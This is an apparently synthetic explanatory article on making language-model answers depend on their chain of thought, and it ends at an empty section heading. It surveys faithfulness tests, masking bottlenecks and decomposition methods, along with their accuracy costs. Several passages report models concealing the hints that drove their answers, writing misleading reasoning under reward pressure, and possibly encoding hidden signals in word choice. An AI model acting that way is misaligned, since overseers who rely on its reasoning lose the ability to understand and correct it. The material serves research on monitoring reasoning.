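# Training language models so that answers must depend on the chain of thought, and what it costs in performance

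## What it means for an answer to depend on its reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a hard question, many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or simply the reasoning, before stating an answer. This raises accuracy on many tasks. It also lets a developer read the steps to learn why a model recommended a treatment or whether it cheated on a coding task. Reading them for this purpose assumes that the steps influenced the answer, but experiments since 2023 have shown that they often had little influence. Several families of training methods aim to make answers depend on the steps, and much of the debate about these methods is over how much they reduce accuracy.

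### The shortcut

Write Q for the question, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. The model first draws C given Q, then draws A given everything written so far:

p(C, A | Q) = p(C | Q) · p(A | Q, C)

This identity holds for any three random variables, so by itself it settles nothing about whether the reasoning matters. The trouble lies in the second factor, which still contains Q. The model can read the question again while it writes the answer, and nothing in the formula stops it from working out A from Q alone, with C as so much padding in between. That direct influence is the shortcut. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, a method for closing it, define a faithful process as one in which Q drops out of the second factor:

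p(A | Q, C) = p(A | C)

The question still shapes the answer under this definition, but only by way of what C carries.

Attention makes the shortcut possible. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every token has a vector of numbers at each layer, and attention updates that vector with information from earlier tokens. The network scores each earlier token for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in the tokens' contributions in those proportions. Answer tokens can put weight on Q as easily as on C, so an ordinary model can disregard its reasoning or use only part of it. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) starts from this problem. An attention mask blocks chosen connections by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

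A multiple-choice question from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, illustrates the shortcut. Of all Huhulians, 30% own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of Huhulians own at least four? The options include (B) 24% and (D) 7.2%. A model reasons that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and answers (D). Now suppose an experimenter keeps the question but replaces the reasoning with "24% of Huhulians own at least four TVs, so the answer is (B)." If the answer came from C, the model should now answer (B). Suppose it still answers (D), with a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.95 (the figures are invented). Then p(A | Q, C) hardly changes when C does, and the answer depends almost entirely on Q.

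The original transcript gives no sign of this, since its reasoning is flawless. An accuracy score would not reveal it either, because (D) is correct and the model that ignored the planted error scores higher than one that followed it. Making answers depend on the reasoning can therefore lower accuracy, since the model must follow its reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong.

### Faithful, plausible, dependent

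*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two qualities that earlier work had tended to conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. In the paper's example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge in that position.

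Human readers cannot measure faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they end up judging its plausibility. A yes-or-no standard is also close to useless, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a case where it diverges from the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore called for measuring faithfulness by degree.

Dependence is a narrower notion, the degree to which the answer changes when somebody changes the reasoning. Experimenters can test it directly, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning is informative. If C is only "the answer is (D)", A may depend on C completely, yet a reader learns nothing from it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) therefore lists dependence as one of three requirements. The reasoning should determine the answer (sufficiency), the question should add nothing about the answer once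 the reasoning is known (completeness), and changing the reasoning should change the answer (necessity). None of these implies another. For example, reasoning is necessary but incomplete if the model follows its written steps closely while a cue in the question, which the steps never mention, also influences the answer.

### How experimenters test for dependence

Most of the tests in current use derive from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In *early answering*, the experimenter cuts C off after each sentence in turn and asks for a final answer each time. If the truncated versions give the same answer as the full text, the remaining sentences made no difference. The usual summary is the area over the curve (AOC), which is zero when truncation never changes the answer and grows as the answer depends on more of the text.

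*Adding mistakes* is a subtler test. A second model rewrites one sentence of C to contain an error, and the original model continues the reasoning from there and answers. In the Huhulian problem, the inserted error turned 24% into 20%. The continuation arrived at 6%, which is not among the options. The edit changed the model's answer to (C) 4.67%, although (D) is closer to 6%.

The *filler tokens* test replaces C with a row of dots. Lanham and colleagues used it to find out whether the extra computation from a longer text raises accuracy even when the text has no content. Later work uses it to test dependence. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace the reasoning with a single "..." and count it as faithful on this measure if the answer changes.

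Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, took a pair of measures from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an influence into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. They start from a question Q₀, such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, with reasoning C₀ to the effect that the two gods stand for different things. Then they write a variant Q₁, with Neptune in Vulcan's place, and reasoning C₁, which observes that both gods rule the sea. With Acc for accuracy under a given combination of question and reasoning, the two effects are

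direct effect = Acc(Q₀, C₀) − Acc(Q₁, C₀)

indirect effect = Acc(Q₀, C₀) − Acc(Q₀, C₁)

Swapping the question while holding the reasoning C fixed measures the direct effect, which is the question's influence on the answer that bypasses the reasoning. If answers came from C alone, this swap would not change them. Swapping the reasoning while holding the question fixed measures the indirect effect.

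The *hint test* adds a cue to the prompt instead of altering C. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) first find questions on which a cue changes the model's answer. For example, a model correctly answers (A) Mississippian when asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, but answers (B) Hohokam when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. A judge model then checks whether the reasoning behind the changed answer acknowledges the cue's influence. Repeating the cue's words does not count. Models also switch answers for no particular reason in about 1–5% of cases, so a cue is usable only if it causes switches more often than that. For the reasoning models in the study, cues typically caused switches in 10–30% of cases.

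The hint test thus measures whether C reports an influence on the answer, while the other tests measure whether C itself influences the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that omits a hint may just be incomplete, and they found that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it.

### What the first experiments found

The hint test developed from work by Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Lanham and colleagues, Turpin's team gave models worked examples biased towards a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning justified those answers in other ways without mentioning the biased examples. The experiment was designed to produce this failure, and it showed that fluent reasoning can accompany an answer that has a different source.

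Lanham and colleagues studied how common the problem is when prompts aren't designed to mislead the model. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model, trained as a chat assistant, on eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains averaged about four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy without C (%) | Accuracy with C (%) |
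|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On AQuA, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On the three lowest-ranked tasks, all school-level science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Dependence on the reasoning did not correspond closely to how much the reasoning helped. LogiQA, a set of logic problems from a Chinese civil service exam, ranked second in dependence, although the reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point. Dots in place of reasoning did not improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which suggests that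 the benefit did not come from hidden computation or from information encoded in the wording.

In the most discussed result, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. On addition problems, where the team could set the difficulty, dependence fell as models grew and as the sums got easier. The likely explanation is that a model that can already solve a problem doesn't need the written steps, so low measured dependence may simply reflect competence. All the models came from one family, and *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examined whether the pattern holds for others.

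Paul and colleagues found something similar by swapping reasoning between questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, changed its answer only 30% of the time when they gave it altered reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the older ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56 points and a direct effect of 1, while GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21 and a direct effect of 30. But on StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions like the one about Poseidon, GPT-4 had the larger indirect effect.

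### What ordinary training reinforces

None of this is surprising given how developers train these models. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example responses and adjusts the parameters to make their tokens more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more probable. The main signal for reasoning models is commonly an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely copied reasoning model, describes a first version trained with this reward and another for placing the reasoning between the right tags. The developers deliberately did not constrain the content of the reasoning.

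They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. For each question the model writes a group of responses, 16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1. Each response i receives a reward rᵢ, and the method computes its advantage relative to the group:

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits that keep each step small and the model close to a reference copy.

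With an outcome reward, every token in a response receives the same advantage. If the model reaches the right answer by a shortcut that bypasses its chain of thought, the unused reasoning receives as much credit as reasoning that produced the answer. Placing the chain of thought before the answer in the template does not make the answer depend on it.

Outcome rewards may still help. Chua and Evans point out that writing down a relevant factor, such as the professor's opinion, lets the model weigh it, which may produce more correct answers. Reward models that grade the whole response might instead penalize the model for admitting the influence. Their data fit this argument. When the professor's remark changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the remark's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model built on the same base.

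Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this argument directly. Across all hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For a class of more worrying hints, including one that presented the answer as information the model had accessed without authorisation, the rates were 41% and 19% respectively. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Anthropic then trained an earlier snapshot of Claude with outcome rewards on difficult maths and coding problems. Mentions of hints at first rose by a relative 63% on one benchmark and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20% despite further training. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in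 most of the test settings they disclosed it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These percentages deserve some caution because the questions were multiple-choice and, according to Anthropic, not hard enough to require reasoning. The percentages also vary with the hints and the judge. *Lie to Me* (2026), for example, reports an average of 66.6% for DeepSeek-R1 over five hint types, with a Claude Sonnet model as judge. The plateau is harder to explain away, because it compares the same model at different points in training, under the same procedure. Rewarding correct answers at first made the model somewhat more open about hints, but further training of the same kind had no additional effect.

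### Enforcing dependence and encouraging it

A developer who wants more than that can use structural methods, which put a bottleneck between Q and A, or incentive methods, which leave Q in place but make the model less likely to be rewarded for answering from Q alone. The simplest structural method deletes the question before the model answers, so that the final step can only compute p(A | C). An incentive method might train on examples that pair one question with two different chains of thought and two different answers, so that a model that looked only at the question would get half of them wrong. It might instead reward the model when its answer responds to changes in the reasoning. Paul and colleagues' own training method is an incentive method, because the part of their system that produces the answer still sees the question.

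It can be unclear whether information from the question reaches the answer directly or through the reasoning. Wang and colleagues mask the question while the model writes its answer, which blocks the direct path. But the model computed the internal vectors for the chain of thought while it could still attend to the question, and the answer tokens attend to those vectors, which may hold information about the question that the visible words lack. Wang and colleagues count this information as passing through the reasoning, but a reader who has only the text might not. Jia and colleagues apply a similar mask only while the training algorithm computes its updates. The finished model can attend to the question as usual, so the mask encourages dependence on the reasoning but does not enforce it.

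Wang and colleagues did not begin training with strict enforcement, because a model required to make the chain of thought alone determine the answer can comply by writing the answer into the chain and leaving out the reasoning. This is possible because training checks the answer, and a question has one correct answer but many valid chains of thought.

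## What theory says about forcing answers through the reasoning

In probability terms, Wang and colleagues require the answer A in a faithful process to be conditionally independent of the question Q given the reasoning C. The three variables then form a Markov chain, Q → C → A, which is why some of the methods in this field are called Markovian.

Information bottleneck theory studies how far one can compress an input while keeping what a prediction needs. It assumes that the prediction depends on the input only through the compressed version. An ordinary transformer violates this assumption because the answer can attend directly to the question, a mismatch that *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) calls the "Attention–Markov Incompatibility". The paper aims to shorten reasoning, so it keeps this direct access and treats the question as side information that is always available. A developer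 who wants to learn from the chain of thought how the model reached its answer has more reason to block it.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Two quantities from information theory make the requirements precise. The entropy H(A | C) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer remains for someone who has read C. It is 0 if C settles the answer, 1 if C leaves two equally likely answers and 2 if it leaves four. The conditional mutual information I(Q; A | C) is the amount by which reading Q as well would reduce that uncertainty:

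I(Q; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | Q, C)

Jia and colleagues call the reasoning sufficient if H(A | C) is low and complete if I(Q; A | C) is close to zero. When I(Q; A | C) is exactly zero, the question and answer are conditionally independent given the chain of thought. Necessity is a causal property, so it cannot be determined from unedited transcripts, however many are collected.

A toy task shows how the three differ. The question describes a playing card, the answer is its suit, and all four suits are equally likely.

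| What the model does | Sufficient | Complete | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the suit from Q, writes a correct derivation, and answers without using the derivation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes only the colour, then picks one of the two suits of that colour at random | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes only the colour, then uses Q to choose between the two suits of that colour | No | No | Yes |
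| Writes a derivation that ends in hearts, then gives whichever suit a professor quoted in Q suggested | Yes, to an outside reader | No | No |

The last row needs a qualification. By the formula above, I(Q; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C), so reasoning that fully determines the model's own answer must also be complete. Sufficiency can occur without completeness only because Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with a separate reference model, which stands in for an outside reader. That reader would be certain that the answer is hearts, while the model's actual answer varies with the professor's opinion.

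### What hiding the question costs

Write Y for the correct answer, which may differ from the model's answer A. Language models train on log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct output. Hold the way of writing C fixed, so that Q, C and Y have a fixed joint distribution p, and consider a predictor r that sees only C. Its expected log loss splits into two parts:

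E[−log r(Y | C)] = H(Y | C) + E[KL(p(· | C) ‖ r(· | C))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets match. The best possible loss for a predictor that sees only C is therefore H(Y | C). (Wang and colleagues use the same decomposition in the proofs behind their training method.) An identical argument for a predictor that sees both Q and C gives a best loss of H(Y | Q, C). The difference is

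H(Y | C) − H(Y | Q, C) = I(Y; Q | C)

Hiding the question therefore makes an ideal predictor lose exactly the information about the correct answer that the question would add to the reasoning. This is the expression for completeness with Y in place of A. If the reasoning has captured everything relevant in the question, the predictor loses nothing.

In the card task, suppose C contains only the word "red" or "black". The question determines the suit, but the colour alone leaves two possibilities, so a predictor that sees only C lacks 1 bit of information about the suit. Its accuracy also cannot exceed 50%, because it gives one answer for "red" and one for "black" and so can be right about at most two of the four suits. In general, if C can take m values and there are k equally likely answers, with m smaller than k, accuracy cannot exceed m/k.

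Real chains of thought can hold far more information than this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to about 17 bits, and choosing among four options takes only 2 bits. So when a real model performs worse with the question hidden, the reason will usually be that it left something out of its chain of thought, not that it ran out of space.

Wang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, by masking a growing share of each question while a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B wrote its answer. Accuracy was 71.8% with no masking, 76.6% with 80% of the question masked and 71.4% with all of it masked. They attribute the final drop to the fact that reasoning can be correct without restating the claim being judged, which leaves the model without the information it needs to choose between true and false. With 500 test questions, each accuracy figure has a standard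 error of about two points, so chance may account for part of the pattern.

Hiding the question can increase log loss without reducing accuracy. Suppose hearts is 70% likely given C, and also reading the question would change this to 80% or 60%, equally often. Reading the question then lowers the average log loss by about 0.035 bits, but hearts is the best guess in every case, so accuracy stays at 70%. For ideal predictors, hiding the question can never raise accuracy, because a predictor that sees the question can ignore it.

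### Why a restricted model may still score higher

Trained networks are imperfect predictors, and training changes how they write C. A model that must answer without seeing the question earns more reward when its reasoning contains what the answer needs, so it learns to include more of that information, and I(Y; Q | C) shrinks. Experiments measure the accuracy loss by comparing two models that have learned to write different reasoning, so the measured loss can be smaller than the derivation suggests for either model's text, or even negative.

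Forcing answers through the reasoning could improve performance because of how it affects training. A model that can see the question when it answers may learn a shortcut early on, which leaves little pressure to improve the reasoning. If the question is hidden, answers can improve only through better reasoning text. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* reports that a restricted model scored about one point higher than its unrestricted counterpart on two tasks but lower on three others. Written steps can also be easier to learn from than answers alone. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) prove in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* that seeing intermediate steps reduces the number of examples needed when every step applies the same rule, although their theory does not involve hiding the question.

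Spurious cues are another cause. The derivation assumes that the model will be used on the same distribution of questions for which its predictor is ideal. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a guess from a Stanford professor, correct 75% of the time. Within that distribution the guess is informative about Y, and a model that copies it reaches about 75% accuracy without doing any arithmetic, but it gets every problem wrong where the professor is wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model follow wrong guesses more and more often. A variant in which only the reasoning tokens directly shape the parameter update did substantially better on the problems with wrong guesses. The team's three other interventions did not match it on those problems, even though they also made the model mention the guess more often. Weakening a shortcut may therefore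 protect a model from a misleading cue, but not reliably.

### What a bottleneck does not guarantee

Suppose that a developer has closed the direct route completely. The reasoning may still be of little use to a reader.

The model could copy the question into C. Conditional independence then holds exactly, and performance does not drop because the answering step can use the copy as it would the original. Limiting the length of C is the natural remedy, and it works well for long inputs. In one experiment in *Markovian Transformers*, the model had 50 tokens to carry forward a 200-token passage. But many exam questions are short enough to fit inside any limit that leaves room for reasoning, and a model can paraphrase them. A limit also cannot stop the model from writing down the answer, which may be a single letter.

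Reasoning that merely states the answer can still be sufficient, complete and necessary. Rationalisation is a subtler evasion. In the card task, the model could choose hearts in its internal computation, write a plausible argument for hearts, and then take its answer from that argument. The final step would depend on the text, even though the model had reached its conclusion before writing it. *Markovian Transformers* acknowledges that this could happen and claims sufficiency, not full faithfulness.

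*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a general reason why no bottleneck between the chain of thought and the answer can rule out rationalisation. It treats reasoning tokens as the state of a computation, meaning whatever the next step needs to continue. Different computations can arrive at the same state, so even if the answer depends on every word, the words do not determine which computation produced them.

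The usual reply is that on a hard enough problem the model cannot settle on an answer before it writes. Inside a transformer, information flows upwards through the layers and forwards to later tokens. It can return from a late layer to an early one only when the model writes a token and reads it back, so the number of consecutive steps between tokens is limited. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument precise. It describes the network as a circuit of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path through the circuit that does not pass through an interpretable point, such as a written token. Since many circuits can compute the same function, the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size.

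Finding the shallowest circuit that computes a function is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes it gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. A computation that needs more consecutive operations than a model's bound cannot take place between two tokens, so the model has to write intermediate tokens.

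The argument is sound, but its scope is limited. A path of several thousand operations is long, and nobody has a practical way to tell which everyday questions need a longer one. The easy school science questions in Lanham and colleagues' tests did not, since their model answered them equally well without reasoning. The bound also restricts only serial work, so a network can still run many computations in parallel without writing anything.

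Forcing a model to reason through its text does not guarantee that people can understand that text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect tokens to be interpretable because models learn to write by imitating human text, but they note that this expectation weakens as other training incentives grow. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a firmer rule for which points in the computation count as interpretable in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. The network must have learned from human-understandable data to produce its output there, and developers must not have added new kinds of output, such as continuous vectors, or changed the model so that it reads the tokens as a different type of data. Tokens can still count as interpretable after ordinary reinforcement learning or length penalties, even if these make the text illegible in practice. The team accepted this so that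 developers could assess a design before training it. By their measure, opaque serial depth has grown slowly across open-weight models, mostly in step with the number of layers. This is good evidence that long computations still have to pass through tokens, but little evidence of how readable those tokens are.

The reasoning may also carry information that a reader does not notice, which is called steganography. In the card task, the model could write "red" for diamonds and "Red" for hearts, and distinguish the black suits in a similar way. C would then have four values instead of two, and accuracy could reach 100%, although a reader would learn only the colour. The 50% ceiling therefore depends on the distinctions the network can make, including some that people may overlook.

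Developers discourage such codes with a penalty, usually a KL divergence, on text that the original model would have been unlikely to write. The penalty strongly discourages gibberish and favours ordinary reasoning, because the original model already tends to write that way, but it does little to prevent small signals in natural word choices. Suppose the original model used the two spellings equally often. Choosing one deliberately then adds roughly 1 bit of divergence and removes 1 bit of log loss from the answer, so a penalty with a weight of 0.1 cancels only a tenth of the gain. Developers can also check whether a different model can answer from the same text. Success is evidence against a private code, but text that merely states the answer would also pass.

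Reinforcement learning can produce misleading text when the reward explicitly favours it. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-235B with a reward for correct answers, reduced by the probability that its untrained version would reach the right answer from the same reasoning. The model learned to state the correct answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. Its final answer was the early one, while the untrained version followed the argument. The answer depended on the text, but anyone who took the text at face value would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Two other reward schemes favoured hiding work on one question inside the reasoning about another, but the model found cruder ways to score well and did not hide its work this way.

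### The text and the states behind it

So far C has meant the written text. If a developer deletes the question and the model rereads the reasoning from scratch, that is accurate, because the internal vectors at the reasoning tokens then reflect only the words. Attention masking instead keeps the vectors that the network computed while it could still see the question. Write S for those vectors. What Wang and colleagues prove about their mask is

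p(A | Q, S) = p(A | S)

This is weaker than p(A | Q, C) = p(A | C), because S can contain information about Q that the text lacks. Each token is a single entry in a vocabulary, but the model represents it with a vector of thousands of numbers at every layer. In the card task, the word "red" is the same for hearts and diamonds, but its vectors can differ because the model computed them with different questions in context. A masked model could therefore name the right suit every time, even though someone reading only the text could do no better than 50%.

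How much leakage through the vectors affects answers seems to vary by task. Wang and colleagues swapped the question, kept the reasoning text fixed and counted how often the answer changed. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, masking alone cut the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 36% to 2%, so leakage rarely affected answers. On StrategyQA, their fine-tuned version of the model changed its answer 65% of the time even with the entire question masked. They attribute the high rate to the difficulty of deciding true or false without the claim in view. But two independent guesses from the same true-or-false distribution would differ at most half the time on average. Unless many answers were malformed, information about the new question must have reached the answer through the vectors.

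The measure also has problems. When Wang and colleagues deleted the question on ARC-Easy instead of masking it, swapping the question still changed 20% of answers. A model cannot respond to a question it never sees, so something else, perhaps a change in the answer options, must have contributed. Masking also gave slightly higher accuracy than deletion, 94.4% against 93.8% on ARC-Easy and 86.8% against 85.6% on the harder ARC-Challenge. These gaps are small for 500 questions, but if they are real, part of the reason may be that masking preserves information that a reader of the text might not have.

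Work on filler tokens shows more directly that models can do useful computation while the text contains nothing relevant. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that dots in place of reasoning did not improve accuracy. Baherwani and colleagues repeated the test with 13 newer models and found that filler helped many of them. They inserted a fixed sequence, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer and had the model answer immediately. The sequence was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them. Claude Opus 4.5 still improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained seven points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either.

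Part of the explanation is probably that the model works on the problem at the filler positions. Filler placed before the question, where its tokens cannot attend to the question, gave Opus 4.5 almost no benefit on multiplication. In Qwen3-235B, the team trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer to a code-reading task from the vectors at the filler tokens. With a list of animal names as filler, the classifiers reached 70% accuracy at one of the later layers, compared with 56% without filler and 20% by chance. This shows that the vectors contained information about the answer, but it doesn't show that the model used it.

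Evidence also suggests that filler helps for more than one reason. On multiplication without worked examples, filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the team blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model could not have worked on the question at the blocked filler positions, so this gain may instead come from changes in position or in how the model distributes its attention.

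A model can depend on having tokens between the question and the answer without depending on their content. Removing the count to 100 from Opus 4.5's multiplication prompts would lower accuracy by ten points, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model was using the count as reasoning. Deleting the question and keeping the count would expose the mistake, because the model can't work out the product from the count alone. Masking the question might not expose it, because the vectors at the count's tokens could still hold the product.

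Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length does not fully solve the problem either, because the benefit varied with the choice of filler even though none of it was related to the task. A more informative test is to edit the reasoning so that it implies a specific different answer, then check whether the model gives that answer.

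## Early tests: separated subquestions and external solvers

The first systems to make answers depend on readable intermediate text did so by controlling the input to the answering step. The earliest were text classifiers trained for this purpose. Later systems used existing language models and changed only the prompts and the surrounding software, so they test how separation affects a model that was not trained for it.

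### Classifying from an extract

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a text classifier into two parts. A generator reads the whole document and picks out short fragments, and an encoder predicts the label from those fragments alone. This is a bottleneck, with the document as Q and the extract as C. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), a survey, reports that the system did about as well as one that read the full text, usually keeping no more than 30% of the text.

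A later comparison was less favourable. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the system on BERT, then a standard transformer for classification, and tested it on five datasets. Even the better of two versions scored 2 to 20 points below a full-text classifier on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Training the two parts together was also unstable. On one sentiment dataset, the score ranged from 47 to 84 depending on the random seed.

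Jain and colleagues trained the parts separately instead. One classifier reads the full text and supplies importance scores for its words, and a simple rule keeps the highest-scoring ones. A second classifier is trained only on those extracts. The best versions lost only 1 to 9 points with extracts of the same length, so much of the earlier loss came from the training procedure rather than from the missing text.

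The second classifier receives only the extract, so its prediction must be based on it. But Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily explain why the first stage chose those words or how the second classifier uses them.

### Answering subquestions in isolation

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea of separation to reasoning. Using a chat assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, they compared ordinary chain of thought with two ways of breaking a question into subquestions. One of their examples asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore.

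In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes and answers subquestions one at a time, all in one context. For example, it answers when The Shins formed (1996), then when Paramore formed (2004), and then answers "yes" to the original question, which stays in the context throughout.

*Factored decomposition* spreads the same work over several contexts:

1. The model reads the question and lists subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
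2. Each subquestion that can stand alone goes into a fresh context, where the model answers it without seeing the original question or the other subquestions.
3. The first context receives these answers, and the model fills them into the remaining subquestions. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until it has what it needs.
4. A final prompt shows the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and the model chooses an option.

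If the user adds that the answer is probably no, the contexts that look up the two dates don't contain this remark unless a subquestion repeats it. Factored decomposition therefore protects the writing of C from parts of Q. But it is not a bottleneck, because the final prompt does contain the remark, and the model can still go directly from Q to A.

The team drew 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA questions combine facts about several subjects, and TruthfulQA questions invite common misconceptions. The other two sets, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) and OpenBookQA (school science), also appeared in the earlier experiments. Every method in the table used the same 14 questions as worked examples.

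| | No reasoning | Ordinary chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| Accuracy, StrategyQA (%) | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| Accuracy, OpenBookQA (%) | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| Accuracy, TruthfulQA (%) | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
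| Sensitivity to truncation | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change when every worked example has the answer (A) (points) | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than ordinary reasoning, losing about two-thirds of reasoning's gain over answering directly. On OpenBookQA it did worse than answering directly. Each average covers 1,200 questions and has a standard error of about one point, so the 4.2-point difference is probably real, but the 0.4-point difference between ordinary reasoning and chain-of-thought decomposition could easily be chance.

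Chain-of-thought decomposition, the middle method, helps separate the effect of format from the effect of isolation. It changes the format of ordinary reasoning but keeps everything in one context, and this change accounts for most of the increase in sensitivity to planted mistakes. Factored decomposition adds isolation by answering the subquestions in separate contexts. This second change nearly doubled sensitivity to truncation, cut the damage from a wrong suggestion from 29.1 points to 9.2, and accounts for nearly all of the loss of accuracy. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the prompts differ in other ways, but the team found that the two decomposition methods produced similar subquestions.

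Radhakrishnan and colleagues plotted a tradeoff curve of faithfulness against accuracy. They scored faithfulness by rescaling the results for truncation, planted mistakes and biased prompts to run from 0 to 1, then averaging them. Ordinary reasoning was the most accurate and least faithful, factored decomposition was the least accurate and most faithful, and chain-of-thought decomposition fell in between. Chain-of-thought decomposition scored better than ordinary reasoning on planted mistakes but worse on biased prompts, so its position on the curve depends on weighting the measures equally. The team made no claim about which measure matters more.

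The answers were still far from fully dependent on the reasoning. The team judged that more than two-thirds of the altered reasoning samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but even under factored decomposition, only about one answer in three changed.

Another experiment shows why resistance to bias can be a misleading measure of faithfulness. Users described themselves and their views before asking a question, and the team counted how often the model disagreed with them. A model that ignored the user's description would disagree about half the time. Factored decomposition raised the rate from 4.7% under ordinary reasoning to 14.7%. But the model had often discussed the user's views openly in its reasoning, so their influence was not hidden. The rate probably rose because subquestions left out what the user had said. The team concluded that the increase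 was not clear evidence of greater faithfulness.

Isolation removes useful context in the same way. The model sometimes generated subquestions that were unanswerable without the original question, and repeated them unchanged when it got no answer. Some of the 4.2 points may therefore reflect poor delegation, which training could improve. The team left open how further training would affect the tradeoff.

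### Handing the reasoning to a solver

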